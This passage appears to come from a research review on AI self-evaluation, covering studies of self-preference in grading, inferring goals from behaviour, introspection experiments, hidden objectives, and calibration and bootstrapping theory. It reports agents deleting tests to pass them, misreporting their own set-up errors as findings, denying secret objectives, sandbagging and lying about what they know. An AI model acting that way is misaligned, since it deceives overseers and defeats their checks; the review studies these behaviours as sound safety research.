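In another case the agent seems to have been mistaken. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do Epoch's ordinary work, including a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for the tested models' responses too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the tested models could do. The error resembles the wrong diagnosis in the login example, since the agent attributed an unexpected result to something in the world when its own set-up was at fault.

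Models may also judge finished work differently when it is their own. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's. Some of this preference may have been justified, because GPT had solved more tasks and Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points. Both models overestimated both sets of patches, so a preference for their own work can't explain most of the overconfidence.

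Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models favoured their own output as much as other models did, and sometimes more. An agent with this preference could compare its draft with a better one and still keep its own.

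## Can a system report its own goals and tendencies?

Besides an agent's estimate of its chances of success, an engineer may want to know what the agent is trying to do and how it would behave if the repair went badly. Language models answer both kinds of question fluently. In experiments, they describe with moderate accuracy the preferences that researchers have trained into them. But their accounts of their ordinary tendencies fit other AI models about as well as they fit the model giving the account.

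### Three senses of a goal

"The agent's goal" can mean the goal someone gave it, the goal it states, or the goal that best explains its choices. In the login example, the engineer's instruction and the agent's own account may both be "repair the service", even though "make the tests pass" explains the agent's choices better. The stated goal then matches the instruction but misdescribes the behaviour. An agent can produce this match by repeating its prompt, so it isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

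Researchers need to know which goal explains an agent's choices before they can judge whether its stated goal is right, and working that out is often the hardest part.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates it to revealed preferences in economics, the idea that people's choices show what they want. The method needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. The simplest is that the agent always picks the best action available.

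Even with that assumption, many goals fit the same behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the extreme case of a reward that is always zero, which makes every action equally good and any behaviour optimal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that better experiments can remove some of this ambiguity. An experimenter who designs the agent's situations can identify the differences in rewards that affect its choices, in some settings with only a few situations. No experiment can distinguish an agent's rewards from the same rewards doubled, because doubling them doesn't change its choices, but that difference hardly matters.

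But this result still assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Suppose a planning method $p$ turns a reward $R$ into behaviour $\pi$, and a second method $p'$ does whatever $p$ would do for the opposite reward. Then

$$\pi = p(R) = p'(-R).$$

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't identify an agent's combination of goal and planning method from its behaviour alone, however many situations the observer sees. For example, an agent that is good at getting what it wants behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and is perfectly bad at getting it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, so the observer has to make assumptions about the agent that don't come from observation.

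When the repair agent deletes a test, it could be skilfully making the tests pass or clumsily trying to repair the service. Better information about the service should stop the deletions if the agent is trying to repair it, but might only help the agent find subtler ways to pass if its goal is to make the tests pass.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar ambiguities in a much simpler world. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through small mazes to a goal square. Its moves got worse as the mazes got bigger, although nothing suggests that its goal had weakened. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the agent still picked up the key in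 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The agent may have been pursuing the key as a second goal, or it may have wrongly expected to need it, and its moves would look the same in either case.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively. They examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system pursues a goal to the extent that its actions can be predicted by assuming it optimizes for that goal. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze seems to want cheese. But if the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so an observer can't tell whether the mouse is searching for cheese or just wandering. It is also unclear how specifically to describe the goal, since the mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger.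 Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen description fits the system.

Under this argument, comparing descriptions of an agent's goal can still be useful. An engineer can find that "make the tests pass" predicts the agent's next ten choices better than "repair the service" does, without identifying a single true description of its goal.

Many researchers instead study preferences between options, which require less interpretation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift from survey-style questions to observed choices, because what models say they prefer often differs from what they do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice of tasks and had them perform the ones they picked. The models tended to avoid tedious tasks and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models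 had stronger and more coherent preferences.

A model can rank options consistently without having a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Slama et al., 2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Preferences can also depend on the character a model is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) estimated how much a model valued each task from its choices, then trained a probe to predict these values from the model's activations. The probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted how much other characters valued tasks.

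### Predicting a single response

Self-reports about one response to one prompt are the easiest to check. In the study by Naphade and colleagues described earlier, models predicted their own output better than other models did, but those other models had not learned from the behavior of the model they were predicting. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) had already made a stricter comparison.

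Researchers trained one model to answer questions about its own responses. For example, it might have to give the second character of its answer to "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". If it would have answered "Togo", the right reply is "o". They then trained a second model to predict the first model's responses, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had learned about itself only from its training examples, the second should have predicted it just as well.

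Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour, and trained other models to predict that same behaviour. On types of task that were not in the training, each model predicted itself better than other models could. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with an accuracy 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, achieved when predicting Llama's behaviour. When the researchers retrained a model in a way that changed its behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although the retraining included no examples of self-prediction.

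Before they were trained to predict their own responses, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but models still struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate their own responses, which wouldn't require them to know why they respond as they do.

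### Reporting trained preferences

Researchers can test whether models can report the reasons for their choices by training them to have a tendency and then asking them about it. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a follow-up by Wang and colleagues, who found the same awareness in a model that had learned the behaviour only through a single direction added to its activations.

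"Risk-seeking" is a broad label. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each making one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character picked the option with the higher score,

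$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value for it on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and natural light 40, and the other three attributes are equal. A condo that rates 0.9 for height and 0.7 for light scores −44. One that rates 0.2 and 0.5 scores 4, so Macbeth takes the darker condo with the low ceiling.

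The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights. They then used a new set of the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute. No conversation contained both a choice and a report, so the models couldn't look back at their choices.

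The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the learned weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have achieved this by guessing from what people usually want. Most people like high ceilings, but the weights were random, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike them, and such guesses would be wrong as often as right. Some ordinary preferences might have survived the training and influenced both choices and reports, so Plunkett and colleagues asked the same questions of the original models, without the training. Their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights.

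After the researchers trained the models to give the correct weights for half of the characters, the models' accuracy on the other half improved, with correlations rising to 0.74 and 0.75. In one study of people reporting the weights behind their own choices, the correlation was about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices might also have taught the models to give matching descriptions through a process unrelated to how they choose. The models were also playing characters, so they may have learned something about a character such as Macbeth that they could use both to choose and to answer questions, much as a novelist knows what a character would buy.

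### Faithful and grounded reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) propose two tests for a self-report. A report is faithful if it matches what the system does, and grounded if the process that produces the behaviour also produces the report. They call a report "introspection" only if it passes both tests. If a model learned to choose low ceilings and separately learned to write "I prefer low ceilings", its report would be faithful but not grounded. If further training changed the model's choices, nothing would make the report change too.

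They repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment on open Qwen3 models, training only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. This let them follow a model through its training and look inside it. They measured

$$\text{performance} = \mathrm{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \mathrm{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p),$$

where $p$ is the list of weights they wanted the model to learn, $\hat p$ the weights that its choices imply and $\tilde p$ the weights that it reports.

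The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well long before it learned to report accurately. At an early checkpoint, its performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness was 0.25. By a later one, performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, even though the training included no reports. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. The large model's early reports were much more accurate when it reasoned before answering, so the 0.25 figure applies only to answers given without reasoning.

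Because of the delay, the researchers had two versions of one model that made similar choices but differed in how well they described them. They removed adapter weights layer by layer and found that the later version's preferences were five or six layers earlier in the network than the other version's. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts of the network that produce verbal reports to use it. Another experiment supports this, using a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the model's reports markedly more faithful than training later layers as well.

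The main test compares the internal causes of choices and reports. Atkinson and colleagues added a small adapter to each version and trained both on the same new character. They then gradually increased the adapter from zero to full strength and calculated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, then compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks and 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average over 32 pairs of adapters was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both kinds of model. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

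These scores are estimates of cause and effect, so the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The method can test whether a report is grounded without anyone needing to understand the report. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular model is unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process. Every faithful model in the main test also used the later checkpoint, while every unfaithful one used the earlier, so part of the gap in scores could come from other changes between the checkpoints.

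### Predicting broad tendencies

Users more often want to know about tendencies that nobody deliberately trained, such as whether a model gives in when a user insists on something false. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models' reports of such tendencies on nine evaluations, covering sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and other behaviour. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three of the strongest available both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve configurations.

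Each evaluation consists of many conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is a school or university subject. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject after a user objected, then asked the model to predict these rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across subjects, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

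| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, given its record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model about itself, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
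| The same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, given the items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models given only a description could barely predict where they would misbehave. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in on any subject, and a constant prediction scores zero. Seeing the exact items helped, raising the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour to 0.24. But when the same model was asked what capable AI agents in general would do on the same items, its answers correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28. The difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the general question is better, only that asking a model about itself brings no detectable benefit.

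The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers exaggerates the contrast, because averaging several predictions removes some individual errors. Another comparison avoids this problem by scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

One possible explanation is that the models all behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of a model's behaviour that is its own as

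$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2,$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation of its behaviour with the average of the other models, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If these were 0.6 and 0.9, the share would be 56%. It was about 4% for a test of ability, where most models find the same subjects hard, but about 97% for a test of whether agents break a company's policies. On that test, models given the items still predicted themselves with a correlation of only 0.11.

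The one clear effect of asking about "you" was to lower models' estimates of harmful behaviour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. With the test items, the gap was 9 points. Models rated their own ability higher than that of other agents, so they did not give themselves low numbers on everything. Asking a model about AI agents in general would therefore give a better forecast of harmful behaviour.

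The study does not rule out self-knowledge. A model's predictions from the items still had a small correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour after accounting for how other models behave. In the policy tests, models received only the start of each task, and a system with accurate self-knowledge might still fail to predict a long interaction. Models may also have self-knowledge that they don't report. In a test of misuse under pressure, they denied any misuse when asked about any named model but gave varied, informative answers about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar could not fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. The strongest models did no better than the small ones, but the margin of error is wide enough that they could be modestly better.

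### Why the results differ

One study may have found a correlation of 0.5 and another 0.04 because they asked about different things. A question about how Macbeth weighs ceiling height concerns five numbers that training put into the model, and the model uses the same numbers whenever Macbeth chooses. How often a model gives in on law questions is a rate over many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate. A property of one response, by contrast, is present while the model computes the response, so the model can be trained to report it. This would also explain why Binder and colleagues' models could predict a short answer but not a story. None of these experiments tests this interpretation directly.

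Common sense can't help a model guess randomly chosen weights, so an accurate report of them must come from what the model learned. But a model can often describe its ordinary tendencies well from what it knows about AI assistants in general, which can make it seem to know itself when it doesn't.

Plunkett and colleagues also asked their models about choices made by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, without training the models to have preferences for these characters. The correlation between GPT-4o's reports and its choices was 0.46 before it practiced reporting and 0.71 afterwards. But a model's general ideas about Jean Valjean could shape both the choice and the report. Atkinson and colleagues offer this explanation for the moderately faithful reports of their untrained models. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether another model could have given equally accurate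 reports, so the improvement may not reflect better self-knowledge.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour does not easily make its predictions about itself accurate. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way. The models became better at predicting their behaviour on the kind of question used in training, but not at predicting other kinds of behaviour. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

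### Hidden objectives

A model that denies having a hidden objective may be lying, may not know about the objective, or may not have one. Experiments in which researchers supply the objective can help distinguish these cases.

When the objective is in the prompt, the model has access to it, so falsely denying it is a failure of honesty rather than self-knowledge. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 ordinary tasks along with secret objectives. In one case, it had to book travel for visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, however expensive. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied it. The researchers then trained it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered school-level questions, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. After this training, it admitted nearly every hidden objective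 and almost never confessed to one it didn't have. Its F1 score, which combines these two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0 to 0.98.

The training taught the model to admit its objectives, but the model still carried them out about as often as before. It also reported objectives it had failed to achieve. The model disclosed the goal it had been given, which may not be the goal that best explains its choices.

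An objective that comes from training is harder for a model to report, because no text in its context states it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. At first the models often confessed when asked, and the researchers had to train them not to. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it confessed more readily than models that had learned from examples. A model that has read a description of itself can repeat that description, so its confession may be faithful without being grounded.

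Answers about hidden behaviour are also weak evidence if the model is poor at describing itself. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that Llama 3.3 70B, the most common starting point for models of this kind, introspects unreliably. They also found little evidence that models in seven such families held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The training may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller Qwen model, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have, so a denial from one of the other six might have been roughly true.

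Cooney and colleagues built models whose written reasoning reveals what they know. One treats every user as a woman. When it translates a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. When asked whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then lies and says it has no information. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model could also have a harmful goal without being aware of it, and even a perfectly honest model couldn't report such a goal.

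In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) implanted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained one shared adapter to make any copy describe its own behaviour. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of three sizes described their implanted behaviours less than 10% of the time, and larger models did no better. With it, the smallest model was accurate 38% of the time and the largest 77%. On AuditBench, an AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

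The adapter works best on changes made to a model after the adapter was trained. It led models to describe two newly added behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had those behaviours. It also produces false positives. Two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported doing so in 33% of their answers, but comparable models without that behaviour also reported it in 16% of theirs.

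The hardest test used a version of Llama, similar to the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 described earlier, with 52 odd habits that all served one hidden goal: to get high scores from the automated graders used in training. Over 100 questions, the model reported two of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a habit it had never practised in training but had developed by generalizing from the others. The model never mentioned the goal, so an auditor with only these answers would still have to infer what the habits were for.

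## Can a system verify its own measures from the inside?

In the experiments so far, researchers could tell when a self-evaluation was wrong by comparing it with evidence such as an answer key, a test result or a record of the model's behaviour. A system working alone can only use some of its own beliefs and methods to check others. Philosophers, statisticians and logicians have asked how much such checks can establish, and most of their arguments were originally about people or mathematics.

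### Checking a gauge against itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no evidence about whether it does. She reads it one day and reasons in three steps, which Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out roughly like this:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
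3. So the reading matches the contents of the tank.

Roxanne repeats this on many days with different readings, finds a match every time, and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. She seems to have learned nothing about the gauge, because she got step 2 from the gauge itself, and a broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record.

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. After seeing a record of matches, her odds that the gauge is reliable should be

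$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid \text{reliable})}{P(\text{record} \mid \text{broken})}.$$

Roxanne's method guarantees a perfect record whether the gauge works or is broken, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. Suppose instead that she checks the gauge against a dipstick, and that a broken gauge would show one of four levels at random. A broken gauge would match the dipstick ten times in a row only about once in a million tries, so ten matches would be strong evidence that the gauge works. But if someone had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge, the ratio would be 1 again. A language model repeats Roxanne's procedure if it grades its answers using the same beliefs that produced them.

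Roxanne's reasoning is just as absurd without its last step, where she generalizes from a list of cases. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* removes that step by supposing she already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading then "proves" that it is always right.

Vogel's target was reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge and her reasoning are all reliable, so the theory seems to count her conclusion as justified. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. The obvious fix is to require people to know that the source is reliable first. But to find that out, they need to know that some of the information it gives is true, and they would have to learn that from the same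 source or from another one that also needs checking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces this circle to the ancient Greek sceptics and concludes that there is no fully satisfactory solution.

### Replies to the bootstrapping problem

One reply, from William Alston, accepts the circularity and argues that if a source is in fact reliable, a record compiled with its help can justify someone in believing that it is. Alston also saw why this disappoints people, and compared it to offering "a stone instead of bread". A crystal-ball gazer can make the same argument about the ball, so the argument cannot help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones.

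Vogel preferred to ban the use of a rule to support belief in its own reliability. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, tests this proposal on a person who checks their colour vision by looking at cards. Each card looks red or green, and the person concludes that it is the colour it looks and counts a success. Vogel meant the ban to stop only the final step, from a perfect record to reliability. Cohen supposes that an oracle has told the person that their colour vision is reliable if it works a certain number of times in a row. Once they have counted that many successes, its reliability follows logically. The ban must then either permit this conclusion or forbid the person to draw a simple consequence of two things they know. Cohen thinks the problem starts earlier, because nobody should count even the first card as a success without some other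 check on its colour.

Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping is an unreliable method even though each of its steps is reliable. People could use it on any instrument, and they would conclude that the broken ones work as well as the good ones. This reply depends on which description of Roxanne's reasoning is relevant, which reliabilists have to decide anyway.

Titelbaum's diagnosis doesn't require a full theory of knowledge, only the principle that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests, with true stories if the rumour is right and convincing inventions if it is wrong. The king knows in advance that he will hear nothing to contradict the rumour, so he should learn nothing from the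 stories, even if they happen to be true. The same principle applies to any self-check, so it helps to ask before running one what result would show that the measure is wrong.

### Trust without proof

Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) argues that some sources of belief can't be checked independently in this way. Suppose someone sees a goldfinch outside the window. Another person could look too, or a camera could photograph the scene, but both checks would also rely on perception. Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from it. Perception, memory and reasoning all seem to be basic in this sense.

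The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest, since he would say yes whether or not he was. Reid took the reliability of our faculties as a first principle that needs no proof. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to the hinges on which a door turns. Crispin Wright argues that people are entitled to rely on them without evidence, because any inquiry has to take something for granted and refusing to do so would end in paralysis. Critics answer that this gives us a practical reason to trust our faculties but no reason to think they are accurate.

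Defenders of unproved trust also accept that it has limits. If a person has a specific reason to doubt their colour vision, they cannot remove the doubt by looking at more coloured cards, because the doubt applies to those judgements too. Relying on a faculty to read a result is also different from letting it decide the result. An AI system that runs a test has to rely on its own processing to read the output, but the output can still contradict the system's prediction, as a dipstick reading can contradict a gauge.

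### Dawid's theorem

Probability theory contains its own version of the problem. As an earlier section explained, Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. The reasoning is fairly simple. Suppose the forecaster gives a chance of rain $f_i$ for day $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Someone picks a set of test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before, such as "all days with a forecast near 30%" or "all days after a rainy day". The average error over $n$ of these days is

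$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The forecaster expects each error to be zero on average, given everything known the day before, because $f_i$ is the forecaster's own probability. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the standard deviation of the average error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. Over 10,000 days that is at most half a percentage point, so a gap of 30 points would be at least 60 standard deviations from what the forecaster expects. Dawid used a theorem about fair games to show that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap shrinking to zero.

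Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that, without feedback on outcomes, coherent forecasters expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

### Coherent forecasters who are wrong

Every probability in Dawid's proof is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes what the forecaster must believe about the record, not what the record will be. In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane imagined someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. That person is coherent but will soon see an event they had given a probability of zero.

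Coherence does lead to real calibration in one case, which is when the forecaster's hypotheses include the true one. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the other days, and who starts with no preference among the possible values. After $r$ rainy days out of $n$, the forecast is

$$\frac{r+1}{n+2},$$

so six rainy days out of ten lead to a forecast of 58%. If the assumption is right, the forecasts approach the true chance. But suppose weather persists, with an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Half of all days are then rainy, and the forecasts settle near 50%. An ordinary calibration test finds no fault. A test restricted to days after rain would find that it rains on 80% of them, but before looking, the forecaster is certain of passing that test as well.

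A forecaster with a bad record can't correct later forecasts to match it without becoming incoherent, because each forecast already took account of the earlier misses. Dawid wondered whether a coherent forecaster could exist who would never need such a correction, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none could. For any forecasting method, imagine a climate in which the chance of rain depends on the day's forecast $x$:

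$$\text{chance of rain} = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } x \le \tfrac12,\\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

No forecast then matches the actual chance of rain. For example, when the forecast is 30%, the chance is 80%, and when the forecast is 90%, the chance is 10%.

Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, which users modify or discard when its predictions fail. He admitted that revising probabilities this way breaks the rules of coherence and does not guarantee better forecasts.

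Some philosophers think that results like Dawid's make Bayesian reasoning arrogant. Related theorems state that Bayesian reasoners must expect their beliefs to converge on the truth. According to *Pride and Probability*, Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this prevents them from admitting that some inquiries typically fail. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Bayesians can doubt they will find the truth if they reject countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Gong et al. (2021) answer that the "modest" beliefs in this proposal aren't really modest, because they can converge to certainty in something false.

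### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration, and a good calibration record proves little, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Oakes's climate defeats any forecaster because the weather responds to the forecast. Foster and Vohra instead let the forecaster choose each forecast partly at random, so the weather can depend on the method and the whole history but not on that day's random draw. They proved that some such methods bring calibration error as close to zero as desired on every possible sequence of weather, without using any information about what causes rain.

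A simpler version that Foster published in 1999 shows how this works. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20%, ..., 100%. For each one, it keeps a tally of the actual number of rainy days minus the number predicted, counting only the days when it gave that forecast. The tally for 0% can't be negative, because no rainy days were predicted, and the tally for 100% can't be positive, because every day was predicted to be rainy. So either some tally is exactly zero, and the forecaster uses that forecast, or there are two neighbouring forecasts where the lower one has a positive tally and the higher one has a negative tally.

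Suppose it has rained on six more days than predicted after 40% forecasts, and on four fewer than predicted after 50% forecasts. The forecaster now chooses at random, saying 40% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. If it rains, a 40% forecast would increase the first error, while a 50% forecast would reduce the second. If it stays dry, these effects are reversed. Because $0.4 \times 6 = 0.6 \times 4$, they nearly cancel on average, so neither kind of weather can increase the errors much. The small remainder comes from the gap between 40% and 50%, and spacing the possible forecasts more closely reduces it.

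Foster and Vohra's forecaster uses only a record of its own past errors, yet it stays calibrated in the long run even if the success rate changes in a way designed to defeat it. This makes it more troubling than the earlier agent that gave every repair a 35% chance, which stays calibrated only while its success rate stays at 35%. Passing a calibration test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about what it is forecasting.

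### Tests that are harder to fake

A stricter examiner could check the forecasts on many subsets of days, such as those after rain or those with a falling barometer. Ehud Lehrer proved in 2001 that a forecaster who randomizes can pass any countable list of such tests at once. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result to every test of a fixed length that someone who knows the true probabilities would be likely to pass. A forecaster who doesn't know them can pass such a test with the same probability as one who does.

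The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could copy them and would probably pass. The minimax theorem implies that the order of play makes no difference in a game like this if both sides can randomize. The forecaster must therefore have a randomized method that does just as well without being told the probabilities.

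Later researchers found tests that escape the result, each at a cost:

| How the test works | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The forecaster hands in a complete theory at the start, with probabilities for every possible future | Forecasts for events that will never happen, and no fixed date by which a false theory must fail |
| Several forecasters take the test together, and the examiner looks at the days on which they disagree | A rival who knows the true probabilities |
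| Faking a pass would require solving very hard computing problems | The assumption that the forecaster can't solve them |

Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proposed a test of the first kind in 2006. Feinberg and Colin Stewart developed the second kind, which compares forecasters, in 2008. If one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain and another gives 70% on the same set of days, the frequency of rain can't match both. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised the third kind in 2009.

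An examiner could use the Brier score instead of a calibration test, but the score has no natural pass mark. A forecaster who knows a coin is fair and gives heads a 50% chance still scores 0.25, so the examiner can interpret a score only by comparing it with that of another forecaster or a simple baseline.

### The limit from logic

A system that reasons by proof might hope to do better than one that reasons by probability, by proving that its proofs can be trusted. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. It applies to formal systems strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic and to describe their own proofs. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it, if such a system can prove that a proof of a statement $P$ would imply the truth of $P$, then it can prove $P$. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" and $\vdash$ for "the system proves",

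$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P.$$

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself: "If $L$ is provable, then $P$."

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $L$ is provable. By the definition of $L$, it can then prove $P$.
2. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if $L$ is provable, then $P$ is provable".
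3. By assumption, it also proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". Together these give "if $L$ is provable, then $P$".
4. That sentence is $L$. The system has now proved $L$, and by step 1 it can prove $P$.

Now let $P$ be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. It can't even prove that it will never prove a contradiction, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

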